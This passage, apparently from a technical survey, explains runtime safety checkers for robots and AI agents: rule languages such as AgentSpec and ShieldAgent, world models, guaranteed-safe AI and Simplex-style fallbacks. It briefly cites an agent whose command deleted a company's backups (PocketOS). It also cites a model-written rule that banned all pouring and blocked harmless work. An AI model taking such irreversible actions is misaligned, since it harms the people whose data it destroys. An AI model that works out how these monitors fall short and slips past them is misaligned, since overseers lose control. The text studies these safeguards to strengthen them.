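Yang and Holvoet's *vGOAL*, a specification language for robots, puts invariants and goals in one place. It describes each robot by its beliefs, goals and messages, and adds rules shared by the whole system: general knowledge, the conditions for each action, and the action's effects. In their test case, three robots move goods between pick-up stations, a delivery point and chargers. Eight areas of the floor are safe, and a ninth is forbidden. A fourth agent, which exists only in software, grants permission to enter most of the safe areas.

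A robot with a delivery to make goes through roughly this cycle:

1. It combines its sensor readings with the general knowledge to work out what is currently true, such as "docked at station 4" or "item 2 is available".
2. It compares those facts with its current goal. A goal that it has already met produces no further action.
3. It derives the actions that would help. It may pick up an item, for instance, only if it has the goal of holding that item, the item is available, its hands are free and it is docked at the right place.
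4. The safety checker compares the resulting decision with the safety requirements. Only safe decisions go on to the robot.

If no useful action is possible, the robot asks the other agents for information or permission. It can also change its goals. After a failed docking, it drops its current goal and heads for a charging station, and after a fatal fault it drops all its goals. In practice, an invariant such as the ban on the forbidden area differs from a goal because the robot is not meant to drop it.

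Checking such a specification in advance means exploring every state the robots could reach, and the number of states grows very quickly as robots and goals are added. At run time, the checker needs to look at only one state. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, explain that the robot has already derived the relevant facts to make its decision, so the check can be as simple as confirming that the required safety facts are among them. They expected this check to take constant time, although deriving the facts still takes computation.

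Speed matters because a late verdict can be as bad as a wrong one. When de Niza and colleagues used a general-purpose logic solver to evaluate the drone's fence condition during flight, they could not guarantee how long an answer would take, so they needed a timer that made the drone hover whenever the answer was late.

Checking a single state is enough only if the invariant already rules out unrecoverable states, as the stopping-distance condition does but □(*d* > 0) does not.

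Before deployment, a model checker explores the whole state space to see whether at least one safe plan reaches all the goals. Yang (2023), in *Verifiably Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Systems*, calls a specification sound only if such a plan exists. The model checker catches invariants too strict for the robots to ever finish their work. The run-time check covers the situation the sensors report.

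Yang claims safety only in the sense that the decision-maker never deliberately pursues something unsafe given its beliefs and goals. A robot that is wrong about its position could still drive into the forbidden area. The safety checker is part of the same program as the decision-maker and uses the same beliefs, so it is less independent than a separate validating agent. The published evidence consists of demonstrations on the three robots, with one run free of errors, one with a minor fault and one with a fatal fault. These show the method working on real hardware but don't give a failure rate.

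### Rules for agents that use tools

Safety rules for an agent that sends emails and runs scripts usually name an event, a condition and a response, rather than a physical limit such as a stopping distance. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for rules in this format. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates (statements that are either true or false), and an enforcement action that follows when the trigger occurs and every predicate is true.

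| Agent | Trigger | Predicate | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment assistant | About to transfer money | The recipient is not a verified family member | Ask the user |
| Household robot | About to pour | The target is not on the list of things that may get wet | Stop |
| Self-driving car | The situation has changed | The vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres | Set distances for following, yielding and overtaking |

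A rule can call for asking the user, stopping, carrying out a preset action, or having the language model reconsider its plan in light of the violation. Evaluating the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a task that lasts 10 or 25 seconds.

The car's rule has the same weakness as the 5 cm trigger. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at about 40 km/h or less. The rule passed every test scenario, but a number in a rule should still come with the calculation behind it. The format allows a predicate that takes speed into account.

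Hand-written rules reduced the household robot's completion rate on hazardous tasks from as high as 79 percent, depending on the category, to zero in all ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Wang and colleagues developed the rules from descriptions of known risks, so the experiment shows that the format can express known hazards but provides little evidence about hazards the rule-writers never considered.

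Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87 percent of risky programs among cases it had not seen. The miss rate for the household robot is unclear. The paper gives 95.56 percent as both the precision of the rules and the share of risky cases stopped, but that share is the recall, which the paper reports as 70.96 percent. When asked to protect important system files, the model listed the files from its examples and left out similar ones. It also did not account for the possibility that a kettle might contain wine. Given a vague instruction about not pouring liquids dangerously, it banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering the plants.

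Organisations often have long policy documents already. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use a language model to turn such documents into rules in temporal logic. From the handbook of the software company GitLab, for example, the model extracts the policy that users must not delete confidential information without authorisation, along with its scope, its definitions and a reference to the original text. It then produces a rule:

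(the data is confidential AND the user is not authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete the data.

Further passes split compound rules, replace vague predicates with ones that software can observe, and merge duplicates. The system then groups the rules by action, so a proposed deletion triggers only the rules about deletion. At run time, *ShieldAgent* searches the agent's history, calls other tools to decide whether each predicate is true, and runs a formal check on each rule.

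Chen and colleagues found that some extracted rules were likely to be inaccurate and that treating all of them as absolute would cause many false alarms, so they give each rule a weight learned from examples. The system compares the weighted score of taking the action with the score of not taking it, and allows the action if the difference is above an adjustable threshold. If the threshold is set to allow a small loss, an action that breaks a low-weight rule can pass. Such a rule is no longer an invariant, so a buyer should ask which rules, if any, remain absolute.

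Chen and colleagues report that, on their own benchmark, *ShieldAgent* identified 90.1 percent of the violated rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent. The results were weaker when it supervised a working web agent. On GitLab tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent, so about half still violated it.

A formula can also be well formed but mean the wrong thing. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Schneider advises checking hand-written policies by deriving consequences from the formula, or running it on concrete scenarios, and comparing the results with what people intended. The same advice applies to translated formulas. For the GitLab rule, a reviewer might try an authorised user, an unauthorised one, and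 a user whose authorisation expired yesterday. The last case would probably show that "authorised" needs a time attached.

### Missing rules, conflicting rules and hazards nobody can write down

A correct rule can still leave a gap if its predicates don't cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider's ban on sending after reading works only if "send" includes every way a program can get information out, and some of those may be deep inside the system. For a coding agent, sending might include pushing code to a public repository or visiting a web address that has data in it.

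An invariant can list what is forbidden or what is allowed, and the choice determines whether an omission causes a miss or a false alarm. The o1 model's list of protected files named forbidden targets, so every file it left out was a potential miss. The pouring rule lists the things that may get wet, so anything left out causes a false alarm instead. That single rule covered 96 risky scenarios. Listing what is allowed is the safer default where a needless refusal does little harm. Users will soon report what is missing from such a list, but they are much less likely to report a dangerous action that went through unnoticed.

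Prohibitions are easy to combine, since a monitor can block any action that breaks one of them. But each new prohibition leaves fewer actions to choose from, and together they can rule out every action. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least a metre away from people and must never stop in a fire exit. If someone steps in front of it while it is crossing the exit and someone else is close behind, it can't drive on or reverse without breaking the distance rule, or stop without breaking the exit rule.

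Ligatti and colleagues show that no monitor can enforce a policy that even an empty run would violate, so they consider only policies under which doing nothing is acceptable. Most software can meet that condition, but an aircraft in flight and the robot in the fire exit can't. Designers of moving machines must therefore look for states in which every available action breaks some invariant, and treat those states themselves as unsafe. This adds a rule that the delivery robot may enter the exit only when the far side is clear. Other people's behaviour can still force a conflict, so designers also need to rank the invariants in advance, as in the F-16's Auto GCAS, where "do no harm" ranked above preventing collisions.

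Responses can conflict as well. If two *AgentSpec* rules have the same trigger, one might call for stopping and the other for carrying out a preset action, and the rule format has no field for priority. In *ShieldAgent*, refining the rules one at a time can introduce contradictions, so a later pass compares similar rules. A language model does that work too. Chen and colleagues make review by human experts optional, but it should probably be required for rules that protect anything valuable.

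Some requirements, such as Schneider's example of the flow of secret information, can't be expressed as a rule about a single run. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't observe those other runs. Designers therefore enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading a file. The ban stops that leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

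Other requirements depend on a judgement. The GitLab rule uses "confidential" as a predicate, and someone or something has to decide whether it applies to a particular file. If a language model decides, the rule's exact logic doesn't make that decision any more reliable. The right answer can also depend on where the agent is used. Wang and colleagues point out that a hospital might forbid an agent to adjust medication doses by itself while a research laboratory allows it.

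Designers can't write invariants for hazards nobody has thought of, but they can limit the agent's permissions to what its task needs, require a person's approval for any irreversible action, and turn each near miss into a new rule. Each new rule needs the same checks as the old ones, since it may conflict with them or block work that people rely on.

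## Building the world model and judging whether it is adequate

An invariant describes what must not happen, but a validating agent also needs a world model to predict which actions would cause it. Designers can choose among several kinds of model, which differ in the resources they require and in how much anyone can learn about their errors.

### Kinds of model and what they cost

| Kind of model | Main cost | Main weakness |
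|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion with error bounds | Measuring the machine and bounding whatever varies | Covers only what follows known physics |
| Hand-written transition rules | Experts' time to write each action's conditions and effects | Omits any effect nobody wrote down |
| Simulator run inside the agent | Computing time in every cycle | Contains only the objects and behaviour its builders put in |
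| Discrete probabilistic model learned from data | Many recorded examples of each action | Rare outcomes may be missing from the records |
| Language model asked what will happen | One extra model call per action | Has no known error bound |
| Trial execution in a sandbox | A faithful copy of the environment, and time to run the trial | Misses effects outside the copy |

Equations of motion allow the strongest claims because engineers can build the error into them. If tests show that a robot brakes at between 1.5 and 2 m/s², the validating agent can assume 1.5. Ignoring reaction time, it then allows 33 cm to stop from 1 m/s, instead of the 25 cm needed at 2 m/s².

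Transition rules list what each action requires and what it changes, as in the *vGOAL* warehouse robots. For example, after a robot picks up an item, the item is in its gripper and no longer at the station. People can read and correct such rules. But if no rule allows for a dropped item, the model will still show the robot holding the item after it falls.

A discrete probabilistic model divides the world into a finite number of states and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one to another. If a robot turned left at a junction 1,000 times and ended up in the wrong lane 20 times, the estimate is 2 percent. If it never ended up in the wrong lane in 1,000 turns, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The number of states can also be a problem, since ten features with ten values each make ten billion states. Software can use such a model to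 build a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Könighofer (2026), in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding.

A language model can answer questions that no equation covers, such as whether deleting a folder would break a website. It may answer well, but nobody can derive a limit on how often it will be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a compromise in which the language model writes a program that makes the predictions. People can then read and test the program before anyone relies on it.

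In a sandbox trial, the checker runs the proposed action on a copy of the system and inspects the result. This can reveal effects that nobody thought to model, but only if the copy includes the parts where they occur. For example, a trial on a copy of PocketOS's database alone would not have revealed that the agent's command would also delete the backups.

Designers can also combine models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rigorous models for a system's own sensors and weaker ones for its dealings with people.

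### A robot that simulates its next move

In an early experiment that used a simulator as the world model, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulated the robot, its surroundings and any nearby robots. The engine ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller and could override its choice of action.

Winfield and colleagues start by imagining a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and scores its danger from 0 for safe to 10 for falling into the hole, with a slow collision scoring 4.

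| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this scene it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the person before they reach the hole.

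In the laboratory, a second robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a virtual square 60 cm across. This robot could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop.

The engine started afresh every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and looked 10 seconds ahead, so the number of actions it could try in each cycle was

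600 × 0.5 / 10 = 30.

Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number of actions that could be tested to 15. Testing each action under ten variations, such as different starting positions, would have left time for only three.

The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When it had one other robot to protect, it left its path each time, made the other robot swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its destination.

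The experimenters then added a second robot to protect, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title, reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In the runs where the robot saved neither of the others, it had enough time to save one, but it kept changing direction as it detected the danger to each, until it was too late for both. The experimenters had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Small differences in starting position and timing often broke the tie, which is why the robot succeeded as often as it did.

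The dithering also points to a gap in the world model. Each simulation predicted what would happen if the robot continued an action for up to 10 seconds, but the real robot could switch actions after half a second. A prediction that going left would save another robot was therefore accurate only if the rescuer kept going left. Requiring the rescuer to finish any rescue it began would probably have saved one robot in most of the failed runs. A validating agent that chooses between replacement actions needs a similar rule, or a model that includes its own future decisions.

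### When learned perception builds the model

The tracking system told Winfield's robot where everything was. A self-driving car has to work this out from cameras and laser scanners, and machine-learned software does much of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that this weakens even a perfectly programmed check:

1. To judge a proposed action, the check simulates it against the car's model of the road.
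2. The verdict can therefore be wrong whenever the model is wrong.
3. Learned perception supplies the contents of the model, such as the positions of pedestrians.
4. Engineers do not understand in detail how the learned software produces its output, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet.
5. Nobody can therefore justify strong confidence in the verdict, however carefully they have verified the checking code.

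The amount of testing needed grows quickly when failures have to be very rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million miles, it would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a hundred million miles, it would have to drive about 300 million. The result holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

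Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing and analysis can be enough for some simple learned components, such as one that detects whether a car is on a highway or in city traffic. Their argument is strongest where the perception task is complex and a single error can kill.

Their near-term remedy is a simpler check with its own model. Automatic emergency braking can use radar and the equations of vehicle motion, and engineers can assure it for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. However, it may brake needlessly or harshly and cause a rear-end collision, and it does not address other hazards.

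Bloomfield and Rushby would add a layer between the main system and the emergency braking system. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency braking system would brake hard at close range. The added layer, a separate learned system with a different model of the road, could treat the object as a possible hazard much earlier and have the car change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because its only purpose is to make emergency braking less frequent.

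In the longer term they favour perception that works in the opposite direction, in which the model predicts what the sensors should report and the system corrects the model when the readings differ. An unexpectedly large difference would trigger slower, more careful processing. The differences would continuously indicate how accurate the model is, except about things the sensors can't detect. A pedestrian hidden behind a van, for example, would produce no unexpected readings until they stepped out.

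In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the check may need AI too, since perception is difficult without it. They recommend using different software for the check than for the main system, which brings back the problem of shared faults.

They are harsher about language models, which in their view have no world model, although they allow that implicit ones may emerge from training. Whether they are right matters little to someone judging a validating agent, because even if a language model contains a good world model, a reviewer can't yet read and check it as they could a set of equations.

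### Rare futures that a model leaves out

A model that predicts well most of the time may still leave out the events that matter most for safety. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The crossing will most likely stay clear, but there is a small chance that a pedestrian will step out from behind something that blocks the car's view. Whether it is acceptable to accelerate may depend on that unlikely event.

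Developers often train world models to make the recorded data as likely as possible, or to reproduce it accurately. Such training gives little weight to rare events. If an event has probability *p* and the model predicts *q*, the usual measure of error grows on average by

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one turn in 1,000 and the model puts the chance at one in 10,000. This tenfold underestimate adds 0.0014 to the average error. Predicting 45 percent for an event that happens half the time adds 0.005, more than three times as much. Training therefore does more to correct the small mistake about a common event than the large one about the pedestrian. If the data contains no hidden pedestrians, leaving them out of the model does not increase this error. Parmar (2026) writes in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that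 errors in learned simulators also compound as they predict further ahead.

Ma and colleagues point out that calibrating the model can't recover a hazard the model doesn't represent. Calibration only adjusts the model's probabilities, so that events assigned a 1 percent probability happen 1 percent of the time.

Suppose half of all junctions have a parked van that hides the crossing. A pedestrian steps out in 2 of every 1,000 turns at those junctions and never at the others. If the model's internal summary leaves out parked vans, the model has to give both kinds of junction the same prediction. The most accurate one is 1 in 1,000, which is perfectly calibrated on average. A validating agent with a limit of 1.5 in 1,000 would then let the car accelerate at every junction, including those with vans, where the true risk is above the limit. Recalibrating can only change the prediction for all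 junctions together, so the car would either accelerate past every van or stop at every clear crossing. If the model leaves out pedestrians altogether, it produces no probability to recalibrate.

Developers have to fix this earlier, when they decide what the model represents. Ma and colleagues propose training it to predict risk and the chance of recovery as well as the next scene. Developers could also train it on rare events more often, though they would then have to correct its probabilities. While the car is driving, the model should keep the most likely future and any credible alternative that could change the decision. An alternative is credible if something supports it, such as a blocked view or a record of similar near misses. Without that condition, the model could predict so many hazards that the car never moves. The car could also creep forward to get a better view before deciding.

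Other people react to what a self-driving car does, so a model that predicts traffic without accounting for the car's own action can be wrong about the effects of both waiting and accelerating. A series of acceptable decisions can also add up to a bad outcome, as when a slightly aggressive merge causes a chain of braking further back.

Their paper makes an argument and proposes research, but it includes no experiment showing that the new kind of model works. The diagnosis is still convincing because the calibration problem follows from the information the model has discarded.

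Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to predict the effect of visibility getting worse during a journey. If drivers slow down in fog, the data may show few serious crashes in fog, and a model that ignores the lower speeds could approve driving through it at full speed. For this reason, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of both the system and its environment.

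### Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want to make an explicit world model the basis for controlling very capable AI. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the AI will break the specification. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs.

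The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 uses a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses learned models of cause and effect, which developers test against accepted scientific models. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

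The guarantee always depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe according to the model, the system will be safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a system that takes ten steps a second, with *ε* at one in a million, this lower bound is about 96 percent for an hour and 42 percent for a day. The real system may be safer than this, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

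The main objection is that adequate models may be impossible to get. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro earlier proposed that machines for making DNA should require proof that a sequence is safe, but Hatfield-Dodds says biology is nowhere near being able to provide such proofs. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

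Supporters have offered several replies, which differ a good deal in strength.

One reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, and the specification needs nothing more, the missing detail doesn't matter. At the left turn, a model could allow for a pedestrian behind every van without estimating how likely one is. The validating agent would then require the car to go slowly enough to stop in time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car needs 5.6 metres to stop from 8 m/s but only 0.65 metres from 2 m/s. The drawback is that the car must slow down for every van. This reply works well for motion, where physics limits what can happen. One of Ammann's critics asked for a similar limit on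 human psychology, and it is hard to imagine one that would still let an AI have a useful conversation.

Ammann also proposes comparing observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switching to a backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the name but not of the design, because a proof that depends on an assumption is more useful when something checks the assumption, as with Dennis's cruise control monitor. The backup still needs enough time to act after observations and predictions diverge.

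Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI could be dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. This argument seems weak, because the AI's ability to predict events doesn't give people a model they can inspect. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and helps a reviewer, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

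Omohundro's reply about DNA may be the most useful one for builders. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would check only whether the requested sequence is on it. The validating agent would not need most of the world model, because experts would make the difficult judgement about which sequences are harmful and could take their time. A payment agent that may pay only approved recipients works in the same way.

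Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. Power grids and supply chains are good candidates, but chatbots are not. The two sides disagree less on this point than their language suggests.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that general AI models were improving so fast that there was less need to train specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. By May 2026 Ammann was the director, and wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on such checks had become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's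 leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Software is a sensible place to start because programs already follow exact rules, so modelling one takes less guesswork than modelling a street.

### Testing whether a model is adequate

A reviewer can test a world model without settling these disputes. Ma and colleagues suggest changing the evidence and seeing whether the decision changes. The table shows this test applied to two agents.

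| Agent | Starting case | Change that should alter the verdict | Change that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Turning left past a crossing that is empty and in full view | Park a van that hides the crossing | Repaint the building opposite |
| Coding agent | Deleting a folder of files that a program can recreate | Put the only copy of the user's work in the folder | Give the folder another meaningless name |

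The test has five steps:

1. Choose a case that the validating agent passes and that has no other serious hazard. If a different invariant already blocks the action, new evidence can't change the verdict.
2. Keep the task, the available actions, the prediction time and the invariants the same throughout.
3. Write down what the verdict should be after the change, then add or remove one piece of evidence.
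4. Run the check again and compare the two verdicts.
5. Repeat with a change that should make no difference.

If the agent still lets the car accelerate after the van appears, its model may not represent hidden areas, or its decision rule may ignore them. The reviewer can look at the predicted futures to tell which. If the verdict changes when the building is a different colour, the model is responding to something irrelevant. An agent that refuses every action or approves every action fails the test because its verdict never changes.

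Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer should run each version many times. If the agent refuses 2 of 20 identical deletions before the change and 3 of 20 after it, the new evidence had no clear effect.

Reviewers can also remove a predicted future, but they must then decide where to reassign its probability. Suppose the car's model gives a 99.3 percent chance of a clear turn, 0.4 percent of a collision with an oncoming car and 0.3 percent of hitting a pedestrian. The total risk is 0.7 percent, so a validating agent with a limit of 0.5 percent rejects the turn. If the reviewer removes the pedestrian collision and adds its 0.3 percent to the clear turn, the risk falls to 0.4 percent and the agent approves the turn. If the reviewer adds the 0.3 percent to the collision with the oncoming car, the risk stays at 0.7 percent and the pedestrian appears not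 to matter. Ma and colleagues therefore require testers to state how they reassign the probability.

Over many cases, the reviewer can count how often an important change altered the verdict as expected, how often an irrelevant change altered it, and how many of the known dangerous futures the model included. Two models being compared should get the same information and computing time, because a model with more time can simulate more futures.

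The results cover only the changes that someone thought to try. Hazard analyses, accident reports and near misses are better sources of changes to test than imagination alone. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a reviewer could ask a validating agent to approve deleting a test database, first with the backups stored elsewhere and then with the backups stored where the same command would erase them.

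## Checking an action when the model's error is bounded

If engineers can bound a world model's error, a validating agent can check a proposed action against every outcome within that bound. A short proof then shows that the system never breaks an invariant, whatever actions anyone proposes. Machines that follow well-known laws of motion can often meet the proof's conditions, but language-model agents usually can't.

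### The proof and its assumptions

The proof needs a slightly stricter meaning of "recoverable" than before. A safe sequence of actions must exist from the current state, and the validating agent must have a fallback that would carry out such a sequence.

At each step, the agent predicts what the proposed action could lead to. If every possible result is a recoverable state, it passes the action. Otherwise it runs the fallback until the next check. The proof is by induction, which means showing that something is true at the start and stays true from each step to the next:

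1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose the state is recoverable at some step. If the agent passes the proposed action, the next state is recoverable, because the agent passes no other kind of action. If it refuses, the fallback runs, and the next state is recoverable because the fallback only has to continue what it has begun.
3. The state is therefore recoverable at every step. A recoverable state breaks no invariant, so the system never breaks one.

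Hsu, Hu and Fisac prove a general version of this result in *The Safety Filter* (2023) and derive several well-known methods from it. The fallback must stay available, even if it never runs.

The proof depends on all of these assumptions:

- The starting state is recoverable.
- The agent's estimate of the current state is wrong by no more than a known amount.
- The real result of every action falls within the range that the model predicts.
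- The fallback works as modelled whenever the agent needs it.
- Each verdict arrives before the action has to begin.
- Nothing moves the system without passing through the check.
- The invariants hold between checks as well as at the moment of each check.

A reviewer can go through this list and ask for the evidence behind each item.

### A robot one metre from a wall

Suppose a robot is 1.0 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and its planner proposes actions that last 0.5 seconds. The fallback is to brake to a halt. The validating agent uses the stopping-distance formula from the discussion of invariants to calculate how much distance the robot would need to stop after the action, then compares this with the distance that would remain.

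| Proposed action | Error allowed for | Distance left | Distance needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | None | 0.50 m | 0.45 m | Pass |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | None | 0.375 m | 0.86 m | Refuse |
| Hold speed | Position wrong by up to 0.1 m | 0.40 m | 0.45 m | Refuse |
| Hold speed | Braking as weak as 1.5 m/s² | 0.50 m | 0.53 m | Refuse |

If the robot accelerated, it would cover 0.625 metres in half a second and reach 1.5 m/s. It would then travel 0.3 metres during the delay and another 0.56 while braking, so it would hit the wall.

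If the measurements are exact, the agent lets the robot hold its speed. Half a second later the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and the planner again proposes holding speed. That would take the robot to the wall, so the agent refuses and brakes, and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

When the position may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the agent has to treat the robot as being at the nearest possible point to the wall. It therefore brakes half a second earlier, even though the robot may well have had enough room. The proof works for both large and small errors, provided the limit is known, but larger errors cause more false alarms.

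Errors also grow as the agent predicts further ahead. If the speed is uncertain by 0.1 m/s, the predicted position is uncertain by 5 centimetres after half a second and by half a metre after five seconds. The agent therefore has to calculate the set of all states the system might reach, called the forward-reachable set. The fallback is acceptable if this set never touches an obstacle and every possible final state is known to be safe, such as standing still.

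### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex design applies the proof directly. It passes the proposer's command while that is safe and otherwise switches to a simpler controller. The agent can decide when to switch by using a formula for the recoverable states that engineers worked out in advance, as for the robot, or by simulating the simpler controller from the predicted state each time.

A formula is quick to evaluate but often hard to find for a complicated machine. Hsu and colleagues describe a general method that works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that is recoverable, but it is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous variables, because the number of states to examine grows quickly with each added variable. Engineers can instead use a formula that covers only some of the recoverable states. The result is still safe, but the agent will refuse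 some actions it could have allowed.

Simulation doesn't require a formula and works better when the surroundings change. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that it relies on an accurate forecast of the whole recovery, which gets harder as the recovery gets longer. The simulation must end in a state where the system can safely stay indefinitely, because otherwise it shows only that the system is safe for the period simulated. A car can stop, an aircraft might circle, and a spacecraft might enter a closed orbit.

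The designer also has to decide when the proposer gets control back. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, a proposer that keeps making the same unsafe request can cause rapid switching between itself and the fallback, known as chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A latched design avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until some further condition is met. The F-16's Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear.

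### Checking the fallback as the system runs

Traditional Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller works from every state in which it might have to take over. This rules out many of the best controllers, including neural networks. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remove the requirement by checking the backup's plan each time:

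1. The proposer chooses a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposer's command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever, such as "stay still".
3. The validating agent simulates the sequence. If the model has errors, it calculates the forward-reachable set instead.
4. If the whole sequence is safe, the agent stores it and carries out the proposer's command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the agent carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

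The induction now applies to the stored sequence. The system must start with one safe sequence, and the agent replaces the stored sequence only with another safe one. Both controllers can be wrong without causing an accident, as long as the model and the checking code are right.

This proof would also hold for an agent that rejected every new sequence, so Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second result about when the agent doesn't interfere. The proposer keeps full control if its commands always lead to recoverable states, if the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and if the agent accepts every safe sequence. Real controllers will rarely meet these conditions perfectly, and missing any of them may cause false alarms.

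They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle 70,000 or 90,000 feet across, and each headed for the opposite side at 807 feet per second. The backup used neural networks adapted from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was intended for two aircraft, so larger groups were a hard test.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Separation required | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
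|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft | No collision in any of the three tests |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500 ft | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision, while black-box Simplex kept them well apart. With four, both methods were safe, but black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines. Changing the required separation for the seven aircraft meant changing one number in the check, whereas the original system would have needed retraining.

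These results show that the logic works when the model is exact, because the agent predicted the flights with the same model that produced them. A single agent also controlled every aircraft, which wouldn't be true of ordinary air traffic. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. A real system would need faster code or several processors.

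Sheikhi and colleagues did allow for errors in a simpler test with seven wheeled robots, whose positions and speeds made up 28 variables. A laptop calculated the forward-reachable set in about 1.5 milliseconds when the measurements were uncertain, and about 2 milliseconds when small disturbances affected every step. This is fast enough for most robots, but these robots' equations were much simpler than an F-16's.

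Replacing every robot's command when only two are about to collide can bring the whole group to a standstill. In simulations with 13 robots crossing a circle, none reached its destination under this rule, because the backup commands kept pushing them all outwards. An improved version switches one robot at a time to its stored commands and repeats the check until the combination is safe. With this change, 94 percent of the robots arrived. The extra checks take time, but the agent can always return to the full stored sequence if time runs out.

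### Requirements about the order of events

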